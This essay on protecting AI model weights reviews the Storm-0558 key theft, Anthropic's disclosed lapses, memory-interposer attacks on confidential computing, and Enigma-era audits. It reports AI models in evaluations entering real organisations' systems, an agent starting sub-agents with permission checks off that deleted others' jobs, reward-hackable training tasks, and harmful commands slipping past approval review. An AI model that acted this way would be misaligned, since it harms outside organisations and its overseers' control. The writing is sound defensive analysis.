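The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts. But customers had asked for a single list of valid keys for consumer and organisational accounts, and when Microsoft provided one, it did not properly update the code that programs used to tell them apart. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, so the attackers could get into almost any Exchange Online account.

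The attackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Don Bacon, a member of Congress. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and they could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group it links to the Chinese government.

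Staff at the State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. They had written their own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day, 16 June. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, and the attackers went back to phishing almost immediately.

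The Board lists several points at which Microsoft could have prevented or limited the attack:

| What Microsoft did | Likely result if it had acted differently |
|---|---|
| Stopped replacing keys by hand before the automatic system was ready | The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 |
| Had no alert for old keys | The same |
| Accepted consumer keys for organisations' accounts | The attackers would not have reached the State or Commerce departments |
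| Did not check for tokens that its own system could not have produced | Microsoft could have stopped or detected the attack itself |

Routine explains why the key still worked, but a programming mistake that Microsoft did not know about let a consumer key open government mailboxes.

Organisations that escape disaster skip steps too, so an inquiry into a disaster may find skipped steps that did not cause it. The Board partly answers this objection by comparing Microsoft with other large cloud companies, which had safeguards for their login systems that Microsoft lacked. The comparison strengthens its conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". But without a count of keys stolen from the other companies, the Board could not show that their safeguards had prevented thefts.

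Microsoft's experience supports Kerckhoffs's warning against relying on people to change keys. But unlike a one-time pad, a signing key can be reused safely. With a sound method and fresh nonces, a company can sign billions of tokens with one key without revealing anything about it. Keeping the 2016 key for so long gave thieves more time to steal it and let them use it for longer once they had it. There is no evidence that its age helped anyone calculate it.

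AI companies also use signed tokens to control which engineers and programs can open a file. Someone who could forge these tokens might log in to a store of model weights as an authorised employee, and the system would decrypt the file for them. Invalidating the key ended Storm-0558's access to new emails, but doing the same at an AI company would not recover weights that had already been copied.

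### What the Board could not establish

Nobody outside Storm-0558 is known to have learned how or when the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who copied the key when the company created it to an attacker with a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. The company was still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory that the system saves when a program fails. It said staff had moved the dump from a protected network to an ordinary one, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a dump containing the key. It admitted the error to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024. It still thought some operational error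 was the most likely explanation, but it had no logs to confirm this.

The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft dated the first break-ins to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so earlier break-ins may have left no record.

The case is therefore good evidence that bad procedure can keep a stolen key useful. It is much weaker evidence about how keys get stolen, because Microsoft had not ruled out a procedural failure, a dishonest insider or a mathematical break of the cryptography.

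### One setting for the filters and the logs

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic's contractors do this on what the company calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025, Anthropic began to release models with filters that block answers that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026 disclosed that for the first eleven months, those filters did not run on any traffic from these platforms.

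The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes the failure to a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged dangerous exchanges for review. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside firms rather than Anthropic, had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these firms, for example in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

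Turning off the logs made the first mistake much harder to notice. Some contractors were hired to ask dangerous questions, so anyone who read a log showing no blocked answers for a month would have suspected a problem.

The duplicate pages in Soviet one-time pads were a similar fault. In both cases, a mistake made far from the users affected the work of thousands of people, while everything still seemed to work. The duplicates did far more damage because American codebreakers already had copies of the telegrams. A dangerous contractor would have had to ask the model the right questions, probably without knowing that the filters were off. Anthropic also still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them for anyone who had done so.

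Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

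That conclusion is probably right, but the check was weakest for red-teamers, the group in which Anthropic thought an attacker might have been. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and five of those 378 came from someone who wanted a weapon, staff had about a 66% chance of missing all five. Red-teamers' questions are also the hardest to judge, because asking for dangerous information is part of their job.

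People at Anthropic seem to have trusted the filters because they had installed them. Nothing published suggests that anyone there knew the filters were off and got used to it, so this is not normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense. The engineers she studied examined the damage and talked themselves into accepting it. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk at all. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes similar problems more likely.

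The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 worked on the same platforms. The Next Web reports that the access route stayed open for several weeks, and that the model was running without biological filters when they reached it. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks.

These contractors acted on purpose, but they needed a flaw that someone else had left unfixed. Their key was also less powerful than an Enigma key, which let the British read messages they had already intercepted. The contractors' key became useless when Anthropic closed the route.

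### An isolation that nobody had checked

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it can break into computers. The tests run on practice machines that are supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed three incidents in which the machines were online and Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

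Anthropic (2026) later traced all four incidents to tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic also faults the models' own behaviour, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now requires testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording was true only if somebody had set up the machines correctly, which its writers had apparently taken for granted.

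Sharing the work between two organisations may have made this easier. Anthropic could assume the partner had checked its own environment, and the partner could assume Anthropic would notice any problems. Heath blamed a similar division of responsibility for some of the gaps Walker exploited in the US Navy.

The Germans also assumed that nobody was reading Enigma, and they kept believing it through repeated reviews of the machine. They had a better excuse, because testing their assumption meant finding signs of codebreaking in the behaviour of an enemy who was working hard to hide it. A tester could have checked the practice machine's isolation by trying to open a website from it. Anthropic's mistake exposed other organisations to its models, rather than exposing its own secrets as the Germans' mistake did.

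In April 2026, before anyone had noticed the January incident, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among other changes, it cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Such accounts tend to accumulate because people complain when they lose access they need but seldom ask to give up access they don't need. However, the company says the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

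### Alarms that people learn to dismiss

A safeguard that works can still fail if people stop believing its warnings. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks and uses automatic checks to look for faulty ones, such as tasks a model can pass by cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It stopped changing them for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

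Security staff share this habit, although faulty training tasks are not themselves a security breach. If 95 of every 100 alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them will be right 95 times. If nobody traces any harm from the other five back to the reviewer, dismissing alarms comes to look like good judgement. Big Yellow Taxi had also given State Department staff false alarms, but they kept investigating its alerts. If they had stopped, the attackers could have kept reading email for longer.

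### Do companies look worse for disclosing more?

Most of the recent examples here come from Anthropic, largely because it published them. Suppose two AI companies each have 20 serious lapses. One searches hard, finds ten and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes one. The first company would look ten times as careless. Similarly, OpenSSL's long list of known flaws made its less closely studied copies look almost perfect.

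The Next Web notes that no rival of Anthropic has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He is more troubled by how long the mistakes lasted and how many exchanges they affected.

Disclosure has also brought Anthropic more questions from Congress, which a company that never searched for incidents would have avoided. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier questions, including whether it could confirm that the three test incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

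However, a company that is willing to publish its security problems may still be bad at finding them. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed the open internet connections only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The contractors' key was discovered through a tip, and Microsoft's stolen key through a customer. People who work with an arrangement every day have trouble seeing what is odd about it. This is a strong argument for disclosure, since one company's report can lead another to check something it had taken for granted. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for publishing.

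Even Anthropic's own report leaves things out. Before publishing it, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of its models, access to internal messages and documents and had it review part of the draft. According to The Next Web, the review called that part candid overall but objected that Anthropic had blacked out all of one incident, which was among the most informative about its models' alignment. The review argued that Anthropic could have published a more general description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and released the report with the incident still blacked out.

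## Which safeguards still work when people make mistakes?

A company can often do better by removing a tempting shortcut than by asking its staff to be more careful, because they will face the same shortcut again tomorrow. A safeguard that removes the shortcut keeps working when the person using it is hurried, bored or fooled. For example, when Frank Rowlett replaced the paper tape in SIGABA's design with rotors, operators no longer had a tape to reuse.

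### A trial of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful file or typing their password into a fake page. Many employers respond with training. UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, tested how much this training helps by sending fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the results.

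The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page. Each group's page gave either general tips or advice about that email, as either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The wording of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. All staff also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had taken it recently did no better than those who were overdue.

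One reason is that people saw the training page only after clicking, so most received no training in any given month. Even when people did see the page, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The trial covered one employer and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, so better training might achieve more elsewhere. But even a larger effect would not help much against an attacker who needs only one success. If each employee has a 10% chance of clicking and training reduces it to 8.3%, an attacker who emails 20 employees has an 82% chance of at least one click, instead of 88%.

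### Why a security key defeats a fake login page

A hardware security key is a small device that proves a user's identity when they log in. It protects people even when they believe a fake login page is real, because they have no secret to type into it.

When an engineer registers the device with the company's login page, the device creates a private key for that page's web address and gives the company the matching public key. At each login, the company sends a fresh random number. The browser passes the device this number and the address of the page that is actually open, and the device signs both together.

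Suppose the engineer opens a fake page whose address differs by one letter. The engineer may not notice, but the device has no private key for that address, so it produces no signature. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't protect against this, because the engineer can type it into the fake page and the attacker can immediately use it on the real page.

Attackers can still bypass the device by stealing the token that a website issues after login, or by forging one, as Storm-0558 did with a Microsoft signing key. The protection also weakens if the company lets people who have lost their device log in with a password and a phone code, since an attacker can then pretend to have lost one. Many of these devices also sign with elliptic curves, which the undisclosed discoveries of 2026 may affect.

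### Anthropic's ten controls

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists hardware security keys among ten notable controls that protect its model weights. Some of the others work without anyone's attention, and some depend on a person looking closely each time.

**Two-party authorisation.** A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Losses rose tenfold at the bank that abolished a similar rule for unissued cards. Such a rule would also have made it harder for John Walker to photograph key lists alone. This safeguard weakens when the second person approves without looking, or hands over their half of the secret, as the bank managers did to visiting engineers.

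Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually has to ask before running a command that the user has not approved in advance. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic found that even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant could get past this review. It thinks users become less cautious because they almost never find anything malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands automatically.

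People who approve access to weights probably face the same problem. Someone who handles 20 requests a day would see about 50,000 in ten years, and perhaps one of them would come from a thief. Airports address a similar problem by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images their screeners check. A company could likewise send its approvers occasional fake requests they should refuse, and measure how many they catch.

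Outdated instructions can remove the approval. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, describes how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff discovered the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there was no record of what it did. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

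**Approved software only.** Employees' computers run only programs on an approved list. A list of exact files would have blocked Flame, the spying software that posed as a Windows update, but a list that accepted anything with Microsoft's signature would have let it in. Neither list would have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied Google's documents with Apple Notes. The list is also hard to keep strict at a company whose engineers constantly write new programs, because anyone allowed to run a programming language can use it to run almost anything.

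**Hourly re-authentication** requires people with privileged cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour, so a stolen login soon expires. In an hour, a thief with a gigabit connection could copy less than a quarter of a 2-terabyte model. If the contractors' key to Mythos Preview had expired this quickly, they would have had to exploit the flaw repeatedly, which might have exposed them sooner. But Storm-0558 could have forged a new token every hour. The control weakens if people approve prompts they did not trigger out of habit, or if an engineer writes a script to renew the login automatically.

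**Egress limits.** We know of no theft of weights that directly tests this safeguard, but a cap on outgoing data could have slowed anyone who tried to download the 38 terabytes that Microsoft accidentally exposed. However, a limit that delays a thief by 200 days also delays a legitimate copy to a new data centre by just as long. Staff therefore need exceptions, and a thief can use any that somebody forgets to close.

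The other five controls would also have limited some past failures:

| Control | A failure it might have prevented or limited | How it can decay |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights | The contractors' use of a stolen key, if the rule had covered the models they reached | Partners get exceptions for their own computers |
| Nobody can write weights to outside storage | Ding's uploads, if Google had applied such a rule to documents | The rules do not cover a new storage service |
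| Networks of different sensitivity are separate | The theft of the CIA's hacking tools | Someone opens a temporary connection and forgets it |
| Central logs produce automatic alerts | Ding's early uploads, which Google logged but did not notice | Staff dismiss alerts, or a setting turns off the logs |
| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks | Storm-0558's use of forged tokens | The list of approved networks keeps growing |

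Anthropic withholds some details of how these controls work. In February it marked one omission from the list, about two-party authorisation, and cited public safety. In the August report, according to the commentary, it blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Redacting them may be sensible, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker. But controls usually weaken through exceptions, so outsiders cannot judge how well these ones work. Kerckhoffs's second condition was that a system should do no harm if the enemy learns how it works. A control does not fully meet that condition if publishing its caveats would be dangerous.

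### How confidential computing works

None of the ten controls keeps weights encrypted while a model is running. Confidential computing is meant to do part of this, including on machines that may belong to another company. It also automates the decision about whether a particular machine should receive the key, which a person could get wrong.

1. The chip's maker builds a secret into each processor and vouches for a signing key that the processor derives from it.
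2. The server loads the software that will run the model into a protected area, and the processor calculates the software's fingerprint.
3. The AI company sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The company's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
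5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
6. The software decrypts the weights there. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the server's memory, and the weights also travel encrypted to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the model's arithmetic.

An administrator who controls the rest of the machine should then see only ciphertext. But people still have to decide which software to approve, and if they approve a bad version, it would receive the key on every machine.

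The protection is also incomplete on GPUs. *CloakLM* explains that GPUs keep the weights unencrypted in their own memory because decrypting them for each calculation would be too slow. The hardware restricts which programs can read that memory, but someone who attached a probe to it might still read the weights. *CloakLM* puts the delay from confidential computing at about 10–20% and reports that most AI services don't use it.

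### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one of them, Battering RAM, using a board that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. The board makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which let the researchers read and alter protected memory.

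The other two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only observe memory traffic. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced in October 2025, was the first to work on the newer DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's Xeon 6 server processors among those affected.

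All three attacks rely on the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor's encryption depends on the data, the memory address and a fixed key. The processor therefore produces the same ciphertext whenever a program writes the same data to the same address.

For example, suppose a program making an ECDSA signature works through the secret nonce one bit at a time, and after each bit writes a 0 or a 1 to the same address. The attacker records four ciphertexts: X, Y, Y, X. Nobody can decrypt X or Y without the key, but there are only two possible values, so the bits must be 0110 or 1001. A real nonce has hundreds of bits, but this pattern would still leave only two possibilities. The pattern is harder to read in real programs, but an attacker who recovers the nonce can calculate the private key, as in the Sony case.

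Programmers often protect secrets by writing code that takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, so that an attacker learns nothing by timing it. *Obelix* (2025) reports that such code is particularly vulnerable to attacks that exploit repeated ciphertexts.

The designers could have prevented the repetition by using a fresh nonce for every write. The first version of SGX, one of Intel's protected areas, did this, but *Obelix* notes that it protected only a small amount of memory and that the method does not scale to many gigabytes. If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte nonce, for example, a server with a terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for the nonces. The designers instead accepted repetition to save space and time. The people using these servers made no mistake, unlike the Tunny operator who sent a message twice.

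The most valuable secret to steal this way is the key that a processor uses to sign its reports. A thief with this key can forge a report that makes an ordinary computer look protected, and the key server may then send that computer the key to the weights. Stolen signing keys also let attackers run AI workloads on Nvidia's GPUs "without any TEE protections", according to the TEE.fail researchers quoted in The Hacker News.

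The attacker needs physical access to a machine to install the board. That rules out most hackers, but not a data-centre technician or a state that can bribe one. A thief could also buy a server with a suitable processor, extract its key at home and use the key to forge the processor's report. The AI company therefore has to check which machine is making a request, as well as what software it runs. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the processor's report. That would defeat a forgery made with the thief's own server, but only if someone keeps the list of endorsed machines accurate and guards the buildings that house them.

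Chip makers answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel gave a similar answer about WireTap and Battering RAM. Both answers match the products' technical documents, but many customers want confidential computing because their workloads run in a building someone else owns. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises the lack of clear messaging and suggests that many users have misunderstood what they are getting.

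A full repair would require changes inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for one "not realistic as of 2026". Some attacks also work without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The processor derives its signing key from this secret, which is stored in fuses that the maker can set only once. If the secret leaks, a company has to replace the processor, not just change a password, much as changing Enigma's wiring would have meant replacing the rotors.

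Despite these attacks, confidential computing still blocks an administrator who logs in remotely and tries to copy the weights, and it forces many other attackers to get into the building. But a company that adopted it and then relaxed its checks on data-centre staff could end up less secure than before.

### When extra guards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear weapons and nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he asked why more security forces may produce less security. He gave three reasons:

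- An added guard may be a traitor, or may introduce a fault that disables the other safeguards.
- Guards who know that others are watching may pay less attention themselves.
- Managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

Adding a second reviewer can make review less reliable if each reviewer relies on the other. If one careful reviewer misses 10% of malicious requests, two equally careful reviewers should together miss only 1%, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. But if each assumes the other will check properly, and so misses 40%, together they miss 16% even when their mistakes are unrelated, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone.

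The first reason depends on what the new guard can do. Suppose one person can open the store of weights, and each person has a 1% chance of being a spy. If the company gives four guards their own keys, the chance that at least one of the five keyholders is a spy rises from 1% to 4.9%. If the guards can only refuse requests, they give a thief no new way in. Two-party authorisation works best when neither person can get the weights alone.

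Sagan's argument is a reason to make sure that each safeguard still works if the others fail, and to test each one separately, rather than to have fewer safeguards. Nobody had tested whether Anthropic's practice machines were really offline, and a single setting turned off both the filters and the logs on its contractor platforms.

AI reviewers may help where human reviewers get bored, but they can share weaknesses with the models they monitor. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.5 to look for harmful actions by its programming agents. In a test on 187 artificial records of subtle attacks, it caught 91%. It flags about 10,000 items a week, which other models filter and summarise before a researcher reads about 20 transcripts. But Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 as similar in training and capabilities to Opus 4.6, one of the models it monitors. If both have the same blind spot, Opus 4.5 adds less protection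 than its test score suggests.

### What SL4 and SL5 would add

The eight layers of security that RAND sets for SL5 help much less if they depend on each other. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all eight is only 0.4%. But if the attacker also has a 5% chance of stealing an administrator's account that opens every layer, the total rises to about 5.4%. Adding more layers would then hardly help, and the company would do better to ensure that no single account can open them all.

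Anthropic's published list lacks two SL4 measures: confidential computing and output limits built into hardware. The egress limits on the list restrict traffic at the network level. If an administrator can change those limits, so can a thief who has taken over the administrator's account. Changing a limit built into hardware could require a visit to the machine.

Recent proposals would also redesign the hardware that holds the weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important projects in AI security, and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. Banks already keep PIN keys in sealed devices that let staff check a PIN but not read the key. A module for weights could similarly accept questions and release only answers. It would be much harder to build because it would have to hold a large model and enough chips to run it,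 whereas a PIN key is tiny.

The experts ranked partnerships with government sixth, partly because no company could achieve some of the measures alone. The six projects they rated best value for money include an online library of security guidance and plans for responding to incidents, and none involves new hardware.

Higher security would slow companies down. Confidential computing would lengthen a ten-second answer to 11 or 12 seconds, based on the delay reported in *CloakLM*. The delays for staff could be more serious. If 200 researchers each spent half an hour a day waiting for approvals, the company would lose 100 hours of work a day, equal to about 12 full-time employees. Researchers would also have to wait for someone to inspect each new piece of software before bringing it onto the isolated network that SL5 requires.

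Companies can avoid some of these delays by having most researchers use models through software that does not expose the weights. The strictest rules then apply only to the few people who maintain the weights. If the secure route is also the quickest, people have less reason to bypass it.

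## Can a lab's security be audited?

Outsiders cannot see how well an AI company guards its model weights, so they have to rely on people who have checked. German forces also relied on investigators to check whether Enigma was secure. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes numerous wartime investigations into whether the enemy was reading it. The investigators kept concluding that nobody could read it regularly, while the British were reading thousands of messages.

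### How German reviewers cleared Enigma

German forces trusted Enigma partly because it had so many possible settings. An NSA booklet, *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, calculates that even an enemy who had captured a machine would face about 10²³ of them, and it calls the resulting confidence "undeserved."

German mathematicians also considered cleverer attacks than trying every key. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal NSA history, they worked out that a codebreaker would need a depth of about 30 messages, and that the plugboard would withstand every attack they knew. But they didn't know about the bombe, which needed only a good crib and didn't have to search the plugboard wirings.

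In late 1939 the Germans got much better evidence from captured Polish papers, which included decrypted German messages and showed that two mathematics students had drawn unusually large salaries. German experts studied Enigma again and recognised that encrypting the message key twice was a weakness. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because they thought this would take a special machine or long work on punched-card equipment. The Poles had in fact built such a machine, and had also cut Zygalski's sheets by hand.

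This was still a useful review, since dropping the repetition in 1940 made the sheets useless. But the reviewers then assumed that they had fixed the only flaw. Meyer and Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, describe how the Germans explained this and later warnings:

| Warning | German explanation |
|---|---|
| Captured Polish papers included decrypted messages (1939) | The Poles might have read a few messages sent in depth |
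| The British found and sank the battleship *Bismarck* (1941) | Loose talk and secret agents |
| Convoys steered around waiting U-boats | Radar and other detection equipment |
| A prisoner described a large British and American "park" of punched-card machines | None, because nobody followed it up |
| An agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats (August 1943) | Radar and treason |
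| Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous for several days (August 1943) | The enemy must have captured or bought the keys |

Meyer thinks the "park" was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park.

Each explanation was plausible by itself, because the Allies did have good radar and did capture keys. The Allies also worked to supply other explanations. According to Ratcliff, commanders could act on a decrypted message only if they had a second source, such as a prisoner's statement, to use as a cover story.

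The reviewers also expected to find that their messages were secure. In September 1941 Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were slipping past his patrol lines and asked whether the enemy was reading his messages. According to the Naval Submarine League, the naval staff replied that this "does not come into question" and began a full investigation. Thimbleby sees the German attitude as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a study of the navy's surviving investigations, found that their methods were flawed and that the investigators did not seriously consider rather obvious signs.

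Meyer writes that by 1944 the Germans behaved as if the Allies were reading Enigma, but they suspected traitors and stolen keys. They forbade operators to send secret information on Enigma, investigated everyone who might come near the keys, and spread their messages over more keys so that one theft would expose less. These measures made the codebreakers' work harder, even though the Germans were mostly wrong about the cause. They never lost confidence in Tunny, however.

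That is surprising, because German experts had already broken an early version of Tunny. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, report that in 1937 Erich Hüttenhain, an astronomer who had just joined the armed forces' cipher bureau, visited the army's developers with a colleague. They found that a message on the machine could be solved within two days. In 1939 Hüttenhain found that he could solve another teleprinter cipher, which the army considered secure, from a hundred letters without a crib. Weierud and Zabell conclude that Germany had the talent but used it badly. Its six major cryptologic organisations seldom cooperated.

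Hüttenhain tried to break the system he was reviewing, which the Enigma reviewers mostly didn't do. The Allies did this routinely, setting up special teams to attack their own ciphers and look for operators' mistakes.

German confidence in Enigma even outlasted the war. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had run the German navy's codebreaking service, still insisted that the Allies had not regularly read Enigma messages. He argued that they would have mentioned it if they had.

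### Why a quiet record proves so little

Bonatz took the absence of known break-ins as evidence of security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that a break-in proves a system insecure, but no length of time without one proves it secure, because someone could still break in later. For example, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't show it was a good password.

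He also concludes that nobody can disprove a claim that a security measure is necessary. Suppose an expert says that a company must replace its keys every month to be secure. Disproving this would require finding a company that is secure without doing so, and nobody can observe that a company is secure. If ten careless companies go ten years without a theft, the expert can answer that their luck will run out. By contrast, a break-in at a company that replaces its keys every month would disprove the claim that monthly replacement is *enough*.

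As a result, new attacks add to the list of things a company must do, but experience never removes anything from it. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who follows it for 100 accounts, with random 40-bit passwords, must remember 4,000 bits, plus about 525 more to know which password belongs to which account. That is as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each password rule may be sensible on its own, but together they require more than almost anyone can remember.

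A company can get around part of the problem by setting security goals, since an auditor can check whether it meets them. But a company that meets all its goals can still be breached by an attack they don't cover. Mathematical proofs of security have the same limit, because they start from assumptions about what the attacker can do.

Herley recommends making claims that could turn out to be wrong, by stating when a measure should make a visible difference. The trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health tested such a claim. If the training worked, trained employees should have clicked on phishing links less often than untrained ones, but they clicked only slightly less often.

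The problem is worse for model weights than Herley's argument suggests. He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, but a company may never learn that someone has copied its weights. People can also explain away clear evidence of a break, as the Germans did with the decrypted messages they held in 1939.

His argument still allows for useful audits. Observations cannot prove that a system is secure, but they can show that a break-in is more or less likely. Similarly, a medical check-up cannot prove that a patient will stay healthy, but it is useful if it looks for the right diseases.

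### What an auditor can establish

Auditors can most easily establish that a safeguard exists. For example, they can check in a company's settings that nobody can open the store of weights without a second person's approval. The settings don't show whether the second person reads the requests, or whether there is another copy of the weights. Auditors normally start from the company's own list of its systems, which won't include a forgotten backup.

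An auditor can also check whether the safeguard worked on a sample of days. Suppose that it failed on five days last year and the auditor examines 25 days chosen at random. The chance of missing all five failures is about 70%:

340/365 × 339/364 × 338/363 × 337/362 × 336/361 ≈ 0.70

Longer failures are easier to catch, but only if the auditor checks the system where they occur. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, so a check of those platforms on almost any day in that period would have revealed the problem. But an auditor who relied on the company's own list of risks, which left those platforms out, would probably not have checked them.

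Hiring attackers to test a lab's security provides stronger evidence when they succeed than when they fail. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state could steal a company's weights, and that hired attackers would succeed 30% of the time if a state could. If they get in, the customer knows that the weights are vulnerable. If they fail, the chance that a state could steal the weights falls only to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). Hired attackers usually have a few weeks and a contract that forbids them to bribe or threaten anyone, while a state may have years and no such restrictions.

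Engineers can certify a bridge by calculating how its steel will behave under a load. Security has no equally reliable theory, and it also has to account for attackers who look for the designer's mistakes. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) describes calls for laws that would predict the consequences of design choices, whatever the technology or attack. But Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little agreement on what a science of security should look like.

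### Audits of the NSA and of card companies

After Edward Snowden copied its files in 2013, the NSA announced reforms to stop anyone from doing it again. The Defense Department's inspector general, a watchdog with legal authority to examine the agency from inside, reviewed some of them and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had made progress but had not fully carried them out. It had not effectively cut the number of people with privileged access to its systems, or the number allowed to transfer data out of them. It had not finished installing software to monitor privileged users, and it did not always lock its server racks.

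This is good evidence that an audit with inside access can find where an organisation has not done what it promised. A questionnaire probably would not have revealed the unlocked racks. The findings are also discouraging, because the NSA had expertise, money and a humiliating leak to motivate it, and three years later it had still not finished. In the same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about twenty years.

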